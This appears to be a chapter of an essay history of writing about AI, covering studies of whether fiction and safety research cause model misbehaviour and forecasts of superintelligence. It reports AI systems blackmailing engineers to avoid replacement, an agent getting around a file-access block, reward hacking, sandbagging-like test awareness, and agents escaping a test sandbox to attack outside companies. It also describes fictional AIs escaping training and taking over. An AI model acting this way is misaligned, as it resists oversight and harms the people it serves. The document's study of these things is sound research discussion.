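Gefter concludes that people have no reason to fear that AIs will trick or destroy them to avoid being shut down, "unless, of course, we tell them to". That exception is large, because people often give careless and overblown orders, as Asimov's engineers and Wiener's factory owner did. Mitchell, who rejects the idea that language models have an instinct to survive, told Gefter that giving these systems access to people's bank accounts could have catastrophic effects "even if they're just role-playing".

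## Do stories about AI make AI systems misbehave? (2025–2026)

If a chatbot plays characters from its training text, some of those characters may come from writing about dangerous machines. In 2023, Shanahan and colleagues could only warn of this. In 2025, researchers began to vary how much of this writing a model learned from, to see whether its behaviour changed.

### Turner's hypothesis

Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* in March 2025 under the forum name TurnTrout (2025). He argued that training a model to predict a blog post about how powerful models will probably have bad goals makes it more likely to adopt bad goals. The hypothesis of *self-fulfilling misalignment* is that text describing AI as dangerous makes models trained on it behave more dangerously. Safety researchers' writing may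 contribute to this as much as novels do, or more, because it describes in detail how a machine could deceive its makers.

The proposed mechanism relies on a model's ability to absorb a statement in training and act on it in a conversation that doesn't mention it. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on sentences such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German" and "Latent AI makes Pangolin". When they told the model that it was Latent's AI, it answered in German. Companies tell almost every chatbot that it is an AI. If its training text often depicts AIs as lying and resisting shutdown, a model might apply those depictions to itself in the same way.

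Some readers objected that a sufficiently intelligent machine would discover deception by itself, whatever its developers left out of the training data. Turner answered that he was concerned with what a model tends to do rather than what it knows. For example, a model trained on more mathematics than programming can still learn about programming, but it may be more inclined to approach problems mathematically.

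He also noticed that the faults people were finding in models closely matched the ones that blog posts and papers had predicted. The writers may have been right, or researchers may find only the faults they look for, or the writing may have caused the faults. Turner told Transformer that the last explanation was still "pretty hypothetical", though he thought the mechanism was probably real.

In one case, writing about AI almost certainly caused the misbehavior. While Anthropic was training Claude 4, the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's published research. A commenter on Turner's post quoted Anthropic's report that the model would mention Jones Foods, a chicken company invented for those experiments. The model couldn't have arrived at that name by reasoning about its own interests. But it learned the name from research transcripts, so the case is little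 evidence that novels have the same effect.

The evidence about fiction is more ambiguous. Turner cited a study that estimated which training passages had most influenced a model's statement that it would prefer to keep running. The top-ranked passage was about HAL 9000. Another commenter, Bronson Schoen, pointed out that Turner had left out the second-ranked passage, which has no AI in it and describes a man dying of thirst who is too weak to crawl away from a snake. A corpus without HAL would still contain many passages about people and animals trying to stay alive.

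### The blackmail tests

Much of the debate is about tests that Anthropic published in 2025. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, describes how the company placed Claude Opus 4 in an invented firm and gave it access to the firm's email. The emails showed that the firm was about to replace the model and that the engineer behind the decision was having an affair. The testers designed the scenario so that the model could either accept being replaced or try blackmail, and they encouraged it to consider the long-term consequences. In most runs, it threatened to expose the affair.

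In June Anthropic reported results for 16 models from several companies. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96 percent of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79 percent. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models were willing to let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert. Anthropic called that setup "extremely contrived" and said that its experiments had forced the models into "binary choices between failure and harm", whereas a real office would offer other options.

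The percentages therefore don't show how often a model would blackmail anyone in ordinary use. Willison (2026) quotes a member of Anthropic's alignment-science team, who told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the exercise was meant to give the company something to describe to policymakers, with "results that are visceral enough to land with people". This doesn't make the results false, since every model could have accepted its replacement. But testers who want a vivid result are likely to write something like a thriller, with a guilty secret left where the threatened machine will find it. A model that has learned from thrillers may then continue the story as a thriller would.

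The models' own explanations suggest a different cause. In a sample printed in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a model with the goal of serving American interests reasons that being decommissioned would end its ability to do so, and that it should therefore use the affair as leverage. This is Omohundro's argument about the chess robot in an office setting. A science fiction writer who commented on Transformer's article thinks that AIs misbehave both in fiction and in reality because avoiding shutdown helps with almost any plan.

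But Omohundro's argument is also on the internet, so a model that gives it may be imitating a machine that reasons this way. Researchers can't tell from a transcript which of these is happening, but they can learn more by changing the training text and seeing whether the behaviour changes.

### Four models trained on different text about AI

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Alignment Pretraining*, which they call the first controlled study of the hypothesis. They trained four language models from scratch, varying only the text about AI. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by commercial standards. It learned from 500 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text, then 50 billion tokens of longer documents and higher-quality text.

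The team trained one model on ordinary text. For another, they filtered out documents that mentioned AI, or that described intelligent non-human beings such as HAL in negative terms. This removed 9.3 percent of the main corpus, which they replaced by repeating remaining documents. The other two models received the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of new documents written by existing language models. In one set of these documents, an AI in a difficult situation does something harmful, while in the other it behaves well, often after considering and rejecting the harmful action. The documents imitated research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film plots.

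The team tested the models with 4,174 questions, each offering a good action and a bad one. The bad action always gave the AI some advantage, such as more resources or a way to avoid shutdown. In one question, the AI has to design its successor, and can either make it faithful to the developers' specification or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions based on books, articles and interviews about AI safety. For 2,671 questions, the new documents included thousands about similar situations. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to test whether what the models had learned carried over to new cases.

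| Training text | Bad action chosen, questions with matching documents | Bad action chosen, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on filtered text did better than the one trained on ordinary text, so something in ordinary writing about AI seems to make a model make worse choices. Good examples helped much more than filtering, and they helped just as much on the held-out questions. The bad examples had little effect on the questions they matched and none on the others.

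A model picking at random would choose the bad action 50 percent of the time. The scores of 45 and 51 percent are both close to that, and a small model may often have been guessing. The model trained on ordinary text therefore seems to have had little preference for good behaviour, rather than a preference for bad.

Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, with about two million sample conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. They also tested the models with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless. With it, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34 percent of the time, and the model given good examples did so 9 percent of the time. The benefit survived post-training, but the conversations contained only 4 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of each model's earlier training data, and commercial companies do far more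 post-training.

Before post-training, the model given bad examples was the worst of the four, but afterwards it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that bad examples give a model a clearer internal representation of bad behaviour, which makes it easier for post-training to suppress. Other researchers had found something similar with toxic language. Chance may also have played a part, because the team had only enough computing time to train each model once, which took about 20,000 hours on a high-end AI chip.

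Bad examples had a larger effect when the team added them only near the end of training, and some of the harm lasted through post-training. Good examples added only in the last 1 percent of training worked almost as well in the finished model as good examples added throughout.

### What counting stories would predict

The 100 stories about an AI facing shutdown, in which the machine resisted in 70 and agreed in 30, give a rough idea of what to expect from such changes. A model that only counts gives resistance a probability equal to its share of the stories. If someone adds *g* stories in which the machine agrees and *b* in which it resists, that share becomes

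q = (70 + b) / (100 + g + b).

| Change to the corpus | Probability of resistance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Remove half of the stories of resistance | 0.54 |
| Remove 90 percent of them | 0.19 |
| Add 100 stories in which the machine agrees | 0.35 |
| Add 270 such stories | 0.19 |
| Add 100 stories in which it resists | 0.85 |

Filtering has to be thorough, because a filter that misses half of the stories hardly changes the prediction. Adding stories can work as well as a thorough filter, but here it takes 270 new stories to match the effect of removing 63.

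Tice and colleagues found that adding good examples cut a model's share of bad actions from 45 to 9 percent, while adding about as many bad examples raised it only to 51 percent. If the model simply copied the AIs it had read about, the bad examples should have had a much larger effect. Suppose it started with 45 bad actions in 100 examples. Adding 400 good examples would lower the share to 9 percent (45/500), but adding 400 bad ones would raise it to 89 percent (445/500). Perhaps the added examples taught the model to recognise which action was bad, while the rest of its corpus, in which people mostly condemn lying and sabotage, gave it reasons not to choose that action, though nobody has shown this.

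Genre matters too, because some of the 100 stories were thrillers and the others were office comedies. If all 270 new stories are comedies, the probability of resistance in a comedy falls from about 0.33 to 0.04, but a model that recognises a thriller will still assign resistance a probability of 0.95. The added stories would not reduce resistance in a test that reads like a thriller, unless the model also drew some general conclusion about how AIs behave.

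### Anthropic's explanation of the blackmail

Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic considered three explanations for the blackmail. The training meant to make Claude well behaved might have accidentally rewarded such conduct. Other training, such as practice at difficult tasks, might have caused it as a side effect. Or the safety training might have left gaps, so that in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

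Kutasov and colleagues concluded that the gaps were largely responsible. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of chats with a user, but in the blackmail test the model used an email system and acted without anyone's direction. They think the model treated the instructions as the opening of a dramatic story, then did what it expected an AI in such a story to do.

They tested this partly by changing the AI's name. In a scenario that gave Claude Sonnet 4 a chance to sabotage cancer research, the model misbehaved significantly more often when the instructions gave the AI a randomly chosen name instead of Claude. That fits the role-play view, in which safety training shaped a character called Claude and a different name led the model to play a different one. But the model often misbehaved under the name Claude too, so the name can explain only part of the problem.

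Kutasov and colleagues also tried to change the model's expectations of AIs in general. They took a model that had only been pretrained, trained it on 14 million tokens of stories (roughly a hundred novels' worth), and then gave it some ordinary chat training. The stories were written by a language model that had been given Claude's constitution, Anthropic's document on how Claude should think and behave. The AIs in the stories follow the constitution, but the stories weren't about blackmail or designed to resemble the tests. The model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without the stories.

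A much larger collection, which combined such stories with documents discussing the constitution, cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. Some of the stories showed an AI setting boundaries, coping with self-criticism or staying calm in a difficult conversation, and described its thoughts. About 12,000 stories of this kind cut misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. Kutasov and colleagues don't know whether the attention to mental health was necessary or any stories about kind and ethical AIs would have worked as well.

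They got even lower rates without fiction. The next table gives averages over three tests of Claude Sonnet 4 (blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime), so its figures aren't comparable with the 65 and 19 percent above.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also discusses its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
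| More examples with reasons | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

Ten thousand examples of the right behaviour made surprisingly little difference until the examples also included reasons. The most impressive result came from training on conversations in which the user, rather than the AI, faced temptation and the AI only gave advice. The model must have learned something general about ethics from them that it could apply in a very different situation.

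Training a model on situations close to the test can also make the test less informative. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then almost never resorted to blackmail. In other situations, it still misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained this way. A model that recognises a test may also behave well only during the test. Transformer cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, of how often models recognised that they were being tested. Sonnet 4 did so less than 10 percent of the time in some evaluations, while Sonnet 4.5 mentioned it more than 80 percent of the time, probably because its training had included such tests.

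### Whether science fiction is to blame

Kutasov and colleagues write that Claude "most likely" learned its expectations about AIs from science fiction. They didn't test this. They began with models that Anthropic had already pretrained, so they could add good stories but not remove the bad ones. Good stories might help regardless of what caused the fault, so an improvement after adding them wouldn't show that bad stories had caused it.

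Tice and colleagues removed news about AI, safety research and fiction all at once. Their filtered model improved, but the result doesn't show which kind of writing had done the harm. The Jones Foods case suggests that safety research was at least partly responsible. To isolate the effect of fiction, someone would have to train one model without stories about AI and another without the news and research, and compare both with a model trained on everything. They would also need larger models, because those in the experiment could only choose between two described actions and couldn't carry out a task like the blackmail test.

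Anthropic's own explanation also depends on gaps in its safety training. A model falls back on what it learned in pretraining only when later training hasn't prepared it for the situation, and three million tokens of advice were enough to prepare it. If a company can correct the bad behaviour with so little text, science fiction could be the source of that behaviour and still be a minor part of the problem.

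Kutasov and colleagues give weaker evidence against the other two explanations than they do for the rest of their case. They report that misbehaviour kept falling when they trained models further by reinforcement learning. But they chose exercises meant to make a model harmless, so the result can't rule out that training on other tasks had caused the misbehaviour.

Bad behaviour can also arise from text that has nothing to do with AI. Quanta Magazine (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model on 6,000 requests for computer code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw but wasn't labelled as insecure. The model then wrote insecure code, as expected, but it also sometimes wrote in unrelated conversations that AI should enslave human beings. Perhaps the insecure code evoked a villain from the model's training text, in which case stories would be partly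 responsible. Tice and colleagues found that good examples in pretraining didn't prevent this effect.

### The case for not worrying

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned machines take over. Some readers told the group that publishing such scenarios might cause the disaster they describe. The group responded with *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, which gives theoretical, empirical and practical reasons for not worrying. It was written before the experiments by Tice's and Kutasov's teams.

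The group argues that, in theory, pretraining has only a minor influence on a model's values and post-training matters more. Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its makers wanted, not like the Terminator. It even seems to share its makers' interest in altruism and animal rights, unlike most people who write on the internet and most fictional robots. A newer kind of post-training rewards models for solving problems in mathematics and programming. The group expects this training to teach models to care about success and seek power, regardless of what they read in pretraining.

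Its example is an AI agent at the software company Replit. The agent was instructed not to edit an important file, but did so because that was the easiest way to complete its task. When Replit blocked its access, the agent wrote a separate program to get around the block, then tried to persuade users to edit the file for it. The group expected reasoning training's share of the computing used to grow from between 1 and 10 percent to about half by 2026. It admits that it has no formal argument that a larger share of the computing means more influence on a model's values.

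The empirical argument concerns an Anthropic experiment on *reward hacking*, earning a high score by a trick instead of doing the task. Researchers trained one version of Claude on invented articles saying that Claude constantly did this, and another on articles saying that it never did. The first version was more likely to reward hack. But the articles came in a separate stage of training after pretraining, which gave them much more weight than they would have had within a huge pretraining corpus. Even simple post-training aimed at behaviour removed most of the difference, although a slight increase remained in one case, which Anthropic didn't explain.

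The practical arguments apply even if the theory is wrong:

- One more scenario is a drop in the ocean, because the corpus already contains thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people.
- If the effect turns out to matter, companies can clean their training data, which is far easier than persuading everyone to stop discussing the subject.
- If bad stories make bad machines, good stories should make good ones, and a company could supply a million of them.
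- Nobody should switch on a superintelligence whose conduct depends on such details. The group compares this to getting into a self-driving car whose destination depends on everything people have ever written, and then begging them not to mention Death Valley.

Later evidence has weakened the theoretical argument. Claude 4 was a poor example, since Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in almost every run of Anthropic's test. One reader had already objected that a model might fall back on characters from pretraining in situations its post-training didn't cover, and Kutasov and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. Tice and colleagues found a gap of 25 percentage points that remained after post-training, though their post-training was light and dealt mainly with toxic language and dangerous requests. But a small amount of training corrected Claude, which supports the group's view that post-training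 can overcome what a model has read. These experiments did not test the group's prediction about training for success.

No single author could write enough to have an effect like the one Tice and colleagues found. The extra 1 percent of text they added to their main corpus came to five billion tokens, or nearly 40,000 novels. A small number of documents can still matter if they describe something very specific, as Anthropic's transcripts did. One expert told the group that documents naming a particular AI are more worrying than those about AI in general, because a later model might take itself to be that AI.

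The later results matched the third practical argument. Good examples worked in both experiments, and worked much better than the bad examples that Tice and colleagues tried.

### Filters, characters and commissioned stories

Turner listed several remedies directed at companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, asked him to add a prominent note saying that people should not stop writing about the danger. Kokotajlo expected others to use the hypothesis as an easy way to dismiss anyone who worried about AI. Turner first refused but then added the note, advising readers to intervene on "AI training, not on human conversations".

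Another commenter, Martin Randall, argued that if unfiltered text can't make a model dangerous, writing about misalignment does no harm, and if it can, somebody has to warn people. Silence would help only in the unlikely case that the warnings were the only harmful text, and he thought it was too late for that because people had already made *2001*. His argument treats the danger as all or nothing, whereas a little more bad text might do a little more harm. But stopping the discussion would also stop the research needed to find out.

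Companies could filter their training data. Transformer reports that a filter works only if it catches roughly 90 percent of the harmful examples, and finding them is difficult. A filter for hostile machines might well miss "With Folded Hands", because Williamson's humanoids are polite and devoted. A filter that removes safety research may also leave a model less able to help with that research. Nor does filtering guarantee good character. In the study by Tice and colleagues, the filtered model scored higher than the unfiltered one on questions designed to detect traits such as narcissism, probably because it had learned little about how an AI should behave and its answers were closer to random.

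The case for removing details of security measures from training data is stronger. Alek Westover of Redwood Research argues that an AI that had to work out for itself how to evade those measures would make more mistakes, giving people a better chance of catching it.

Conditional pretraining is a compromise between keeping the stories and removing them. The company labels stories of harmful AIs as bad, so the model still learns from them but associates the harmful behaviour with the label. It may then recognise similar stories that nobody labelled. However, someone might find a way to use the label to trigger the behaviour it marks.

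Anthropic's main remedy is to write a character for the model to adopt. Its constitution describes the assistant it wants, and the stories and documents give a model many examples of how that assistant would act. But this training doesn't make a model adopt the character fully. The model may give one answer when researchers ask what Claude thinks and another when they ask what the model itself thinks, and this was still true of Claude Opus 4.5.

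A commenter on Turner's post also worried that a well-defined good character makes its opposite easier to bring out. *Weird Generalization & Inductive Backdoors* describes an experiment that supports this. Researchers trained a model on benevolent goals that matched those of the good Terminator in the second film. When they told the model that the year was 1984, it adopted the goals of the killer Terminator in the first film. This training included only good goals, so the model seems to have got the killer's goals from its earlier training on text about the films.

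A few people have begun to produce fiction for models to read. One organisation received a $5,000 grant in 2025 to explore an "AI fiction publishing house". In some experiments, Tice and colleagues used stories from Hyperstition, a group that had curated hundreds of thousands of them.

The experiments suggest that such stories should include temptation. The good examples that worked well often showed an AI considering the harmful action before rejecting it, and Anthropic had better results when its examples included the reasons for a choice. Campbell's *The Machine* (1935) comes close to this pattern, but its machine decides to leave people for their own good without asking them, and a company might not want its assistant to learn that.

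## Superintelligence as a company goal and a matter of state (2023–2026)

In 2010 Hassabis was very reluctant to say "AGI" on a conference stage. In 2023 he and the heads of two rival companies warned that AI might cause human extinction, while all three were trying to build AGI. In September 2026 President Trump ordered American officials to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

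### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names Hinton, Bengio, Altman and Hassabis among the signatories. *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reports that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed.

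The sentence leaves out how AI might kill everyone. People who feared an AI with a misspecified goal could sign it, and so could people who feared that terrorists would use AI to design a virus. This probably helped to attract signatures, but readers had to picture the danger for themselves, and the many who had seen *The Terminator* may have pictured something like the film.

The Los Angeles Times' *Big names in AI warn of risk of extinction from technology* (2023) asked whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Altman had products to sell, and a product that could end the world sounds powerful. But Hinton had just left Google so that he could speak freely, and Altman had written in February 2015, before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Altman seems to have believed the warning and still developed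 the technology.

### Superintelligence as a product

Eight days before the statement, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international agency for superintelligence, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear plants. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how people could control machines much cleverer than themselves. OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had secured so far and gave it four years, but the team lasted ten months. Ilya Sutskever, one of its leaders, left and founded Safe Superintelligence, a company whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence. In January 2025 Altman wrote that OpenAI was turning its aim beyond AGI, to "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". Meta opened its Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Microsoft formed a superintelligence team in November.

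They didn't all mean Good's ultraintelligent machine. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, promised a "personal superintelligence" that would help each user reach their goals and be a better friend. A good assistant might do that without far exceeding people at everything. The term "strong AI" had changed in a similar way after Searle, from an exact claim to a flattering description.

Opponents of developing superintelligence still used the word in its older sense. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban its development until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported over 50,000 signatories.

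### A forecast in the form of a story

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes the arrival of superintelligence month by month. Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI. In 2021 he had written a similar account of the years to 2026, which proved accurate enough that people took the new one seriously.

In the story, a company called OpenBrain uses each of its models to speed up work on the next. By March 2027 it has a program that codes better than the best human programmers. By September, 300,000 copies of a model named Agent-4 are thinking at about 50 times human speed. Research goes only about 50 times faster, because the copies have to share the chips they use to test their ideas. Agent-4's training has taught it to care about succeeding at research and to treat its makers' safety rules as a nuisance. Its makers find signs that it is working against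 them, and a committee votes on whether to continue. In one ending the company continues, and machines loyal to Agent-4 eventually kill everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and people survive, though a handful of them hold almost all the power.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues started from the present, wrote about the next few months, asked what would follow, and continued until they reached an ending. They scrapped the draft and started over several times. They also ran about 25 role-playing exercises, took comments from more than 100 people, and wrote technical supplements on topics such as computing power and dates. Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, rewrote the result to make it enjoyable to read.

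They estimated how fast the machines would improve by guessing how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then dividing by how much AI would speed up the research. Nobody has good data on either number. A step that would take people 20 years takes about five months if AI makes research 50 times faster, and four years if AI makes it only five times faster.

Their dates relied partly on measurements by METR, a non-profit that began as the team that tested GPT-4 for the Alignment Research Center. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes in 50 percent of attempts. The horizon had been doubling every few months, and Kokotajlo's group thought each doubling might take 10 percent less time than the one before. The table shows the effect of that assumption when the first doubling takes 4.5 months.

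| Growth in the time horizon | Equal doublings | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times (10 doublings) | 45 months | 29 months |
| 1 million times (20 doublings) | 90 months | 40 months |
| 1 billion times (30 doublings) | 135 months | 43 months |
| Without limit | Never | 45 months |

If each doubling is quicker than the last, every level of capability arrives within 45 months, so the level a machine has to reach hardly affects the date. A physicist who blogs as titotal made this objection in June 2025. He pointed out that such a curve gives an early date from almost any starting horizon, and that the available data did not establish that doublings were getting quicker. Eli Lifland, one of the co-authors, accepted some of the criticism and moved his dates later.

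### How the forecast did

In February 2026, the group graded its predictions for 2025. Progress on the quantities it could measure had been about 65 percent as fast as in the story. For example, it had expected the best program to score 85 percent on a standard programming test by mid-2025, but the best score was about 75 percent. It judged most of its non-numerical predictions to be on pace. At 65 percent of the speed, the 23 months between publication and the superhuman programmer would become 35, moving that event from March 2027 to about March 2028.

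That is a respectable result, and few forecasters check their own work so openly. But the authors decided for themselves whether a vague prediction had come true, and the early months of the story were the easiest to predict. The story's controversial claims are about what happens after machines take over the research, which they haven't yet done.

Readers also misunderstood the title of "AI 2027". A story has to choose one year, and its authors chose the one they thought was roughly the single most likely, though most of them expected to wait longer. Suppose someone gives AGI a 16 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 14 percent in 2028, and 10, 7 and 5 percent in the three years after that. 2027 is the most likely year, but there is still an 84 percent chance that AGI doesn't arrive then, and the total chance that it has arrived only passes one half in 2031.

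Yudkowsky's warning about fictional evidence, that every added detail makes a story less likely and more convincing, applies fully to *AI 2027*. Writing a story is therefore a poor way to judge how far to trust a forecast, but it is a good way to find gaps that a list of probabilities can leave hidden. Someone who writes "AGI by 2030: 50 percent" need not ask who will own it, what the Chinese government will do about it, or whether there will be enough chips. A storyteller has to answer all of these questions at once, and may discover that the answers conflict.

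Vice-President J. D. Vance said in May 2025 that he had read the story, though there is no sign that it changed what he did. The group published another scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* covered it alongside that month's new models.

### The birds and Sable

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, became a bestseller. Soares runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, formerly Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute. The book includes stories, although Yudkowsky had spent years telling people not to reason from them.

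Yudkowsky and Soares's book contains parables as well as a long scenario. In one parable, birdlike aliens feel strongly that the number of stones in a nest should be prime, and they find it hard to believe that any intelligent species could feel otherwise. The point is that our own values might look as odd to a machine. The parable is a good explanation of Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any values. But because Yudkowsky and Soares made up the aliens, the parable can't be evidence that a machine that learned from human text will have values unlike ours.

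In the scenario, a company runs a new model called Sable overnight on 200,000 chips to work on famous math problems. Sable has developed goals that nobody intended. It realizes that further training may remove them, and arranges its thoughts so that the training leaves those goals unchanged. Later it escapes, acquires money and human helpers, and releases a disease that leaves people dependent on it. It acts this way because it has other uses for the planet people occupy, not because it bears them a grudge.

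Yudkowsky and Soares say that the details of Sable's story aren't a prediction. They compare themselves to someone playing a far better chess player, who can foresee the defeat but not the moves. So nobody can grade the story as Kokotajlo's group graded *AI 2027*. If a real machine took another route, that wouldn't make the book wrong, and if no disaster came for ten years, they could say that nobody had built the machine yet.

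The chess comparison assumes a conflict, since a strong player beats a weak one only when both want to win. Whether a superintelligence would want something incompatible with our survival is still in dispute, and on this question the book relies mainly on an analogy with evolution. Evolution selected people for spreading their genes, yet they invented contraception. This is a real example of training that produced unintended wants, but it is only one example, and no engineer was there to inspect the result and change it.

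### Whether Good's loop has begun

Both stories need machines that improve AI. In a January 2026 essay that Lockwood excerpts, Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that the loop might be "only 1–2 years away" from a generation of AI that builds the next by itself. By September he thought this was "starting to happen". *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because it was getting better at building its successors.

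Anthropic has published an index of how much of its AI research Claude leads under human supervision. The share rose from below 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August. Anthropic used its own models for these ratings, so we should treat the exact figures with some caution. The company also reported finding no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

These findings fit together better than they seem to. If AI does a share *a* of the work in no time at all and people do the rest at their usual speed, research goes faster by a factor of

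1 / (1 − a).

For 26 percent, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35. A doubling needs 50 percent, a fivefold speed-up 80 percent, and a twentyfold one 95 percent. Even 1.35 is too high, because supervision takes time and an experiment needs the same chips whether a person or a machine thinks of it. Under the same formula, most of the acceleration comes when people are doing only the last few percent of the work, so the absence of a doubling in 2026 is weak evidence about 2028.

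Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback from AI into AI research was still too weak to cause runaway improvement. With feedback this weak, each improvement leads only to smaller ones and the total gain levels off, as in the objection Chalmers considered.

Machines now do a substantial part of the work of designing better machines, so the loop has begun in a modest sense. But nothing measured so far shows the runaway that Good expected. Amodei's "drastically faster" may still be true of a few months in the summer, but it is a stronger claim than his company's published measurements support.

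### Forecasters and sceptics

Forecasts made in 2026 vary by more than twenty years. The forecasters include Amodei, his co-founder Jack Clark, users of the prediction site Metaculus, and two panels surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute. One panel consisted of experts and the other of "superforecasters", people with unusually good records on other questions.

| Forecaster | Event | Date or probability |
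|---|---|---|
| Amodei, January | AI builds the next AI by itself | Perhaps within 1 to 2 years |
| Clark, May | AI builds its successor with no human involvement | About 30% by 2027, 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| Superforecasters, spring | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2047 |
| Experts, spring | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | 2050 |

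The forecasts differ partly because their definitions do. The Institute required a machine to outperform nine in ten professionals in every occupation that isn't mainly physical, while Metaculus has a much easier test for its weakly general system. Clark's event could happen without AGI, since a machine might be excellent at AI research and poor at law. Company founders also have an interest in predicting early dates. The Institute has found, however, that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress on benchmarks.

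Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, told the French magazine *Alliancy* in September 2026 that language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. One of his older arguments is that their errors accumulate. If each word a model produces has a probability *e* of taking the answer off course, and the model can't recover, then an answer of *n* words stays on course with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, that probability is 90 percent for 100 words, 37 percent for 1,000, and nearly zero for 10,000.

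The arithmetic is right, but models can correct their mistakes. In May 2026 METR reported that the best model it had tested could complete tasks that take a skilled person at least 16 hours, which would be impossible if models could never recover from an error. LeCun's other main argument has held up better. He says that text leaves out most of what a child learns about the physical world by looking and moving around.

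Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long argued that neural networks are unreliable on unfamiliar problems, disputed in September that OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, amounted to AGI. He is still concerned about AI, which can do harm long before anyone agrees that it is generally intelligent, and he signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a pause in March 2023.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

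In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems. *Agents* are models that can act by themselves, for example by running programs. The test was supposed to be closed, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that the agents reached the open internet and broke into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, whose website hosts AI models and data for other developers.

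METR investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test scored them, rather than to steal the answers. This differs slightly from early reports, which described an attempt to get a higher score.

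Much of this is consistent with a misspecified goal. OpenAI wanted to know how capable its agents were, and the agents pursued a similar but different goal. They did so competently and, as far as anyone can tell, without malice towards Hugging Face, which had nothing to do with the test. Wiener's war-gaming machine also pursued points at the expense of what they stood for. Bostrom's idea of convergent intermediate aims covers this behaviour too, because knowing how it will be scored helps an agent get almost any score.

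But nobody had told the agents to investigate the scoring. In Bostrom's example, the owner specifies paperclips, and the trouble comes from the machine's single-minded pursuit of them. Here the concern with scoring seems to have come from training, which rewards high scores, so the misspecification wasn't in an instruction that someone could have worded more carefully.

Other parts of the incident do resemble an uprising story. Machines that people thought were confined talked among themselves without permission, divided up the work and got out. Amodei called them a "fanatically devoted collective" and described agents sacrificing themselves for the group's success. Čapek's robots also organise, and Jones's Colossus insists on talking to its Soviet counterpart. But the incident lacks the motive of an uprising, since nothing METR reported suggests that the agents resented OpenAI or wanted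 to rule anyone. The self-sacrifice Amodei described is also the opposite of Skynet's behaviour, because Skynet attacks humanity to avoid being shut down.

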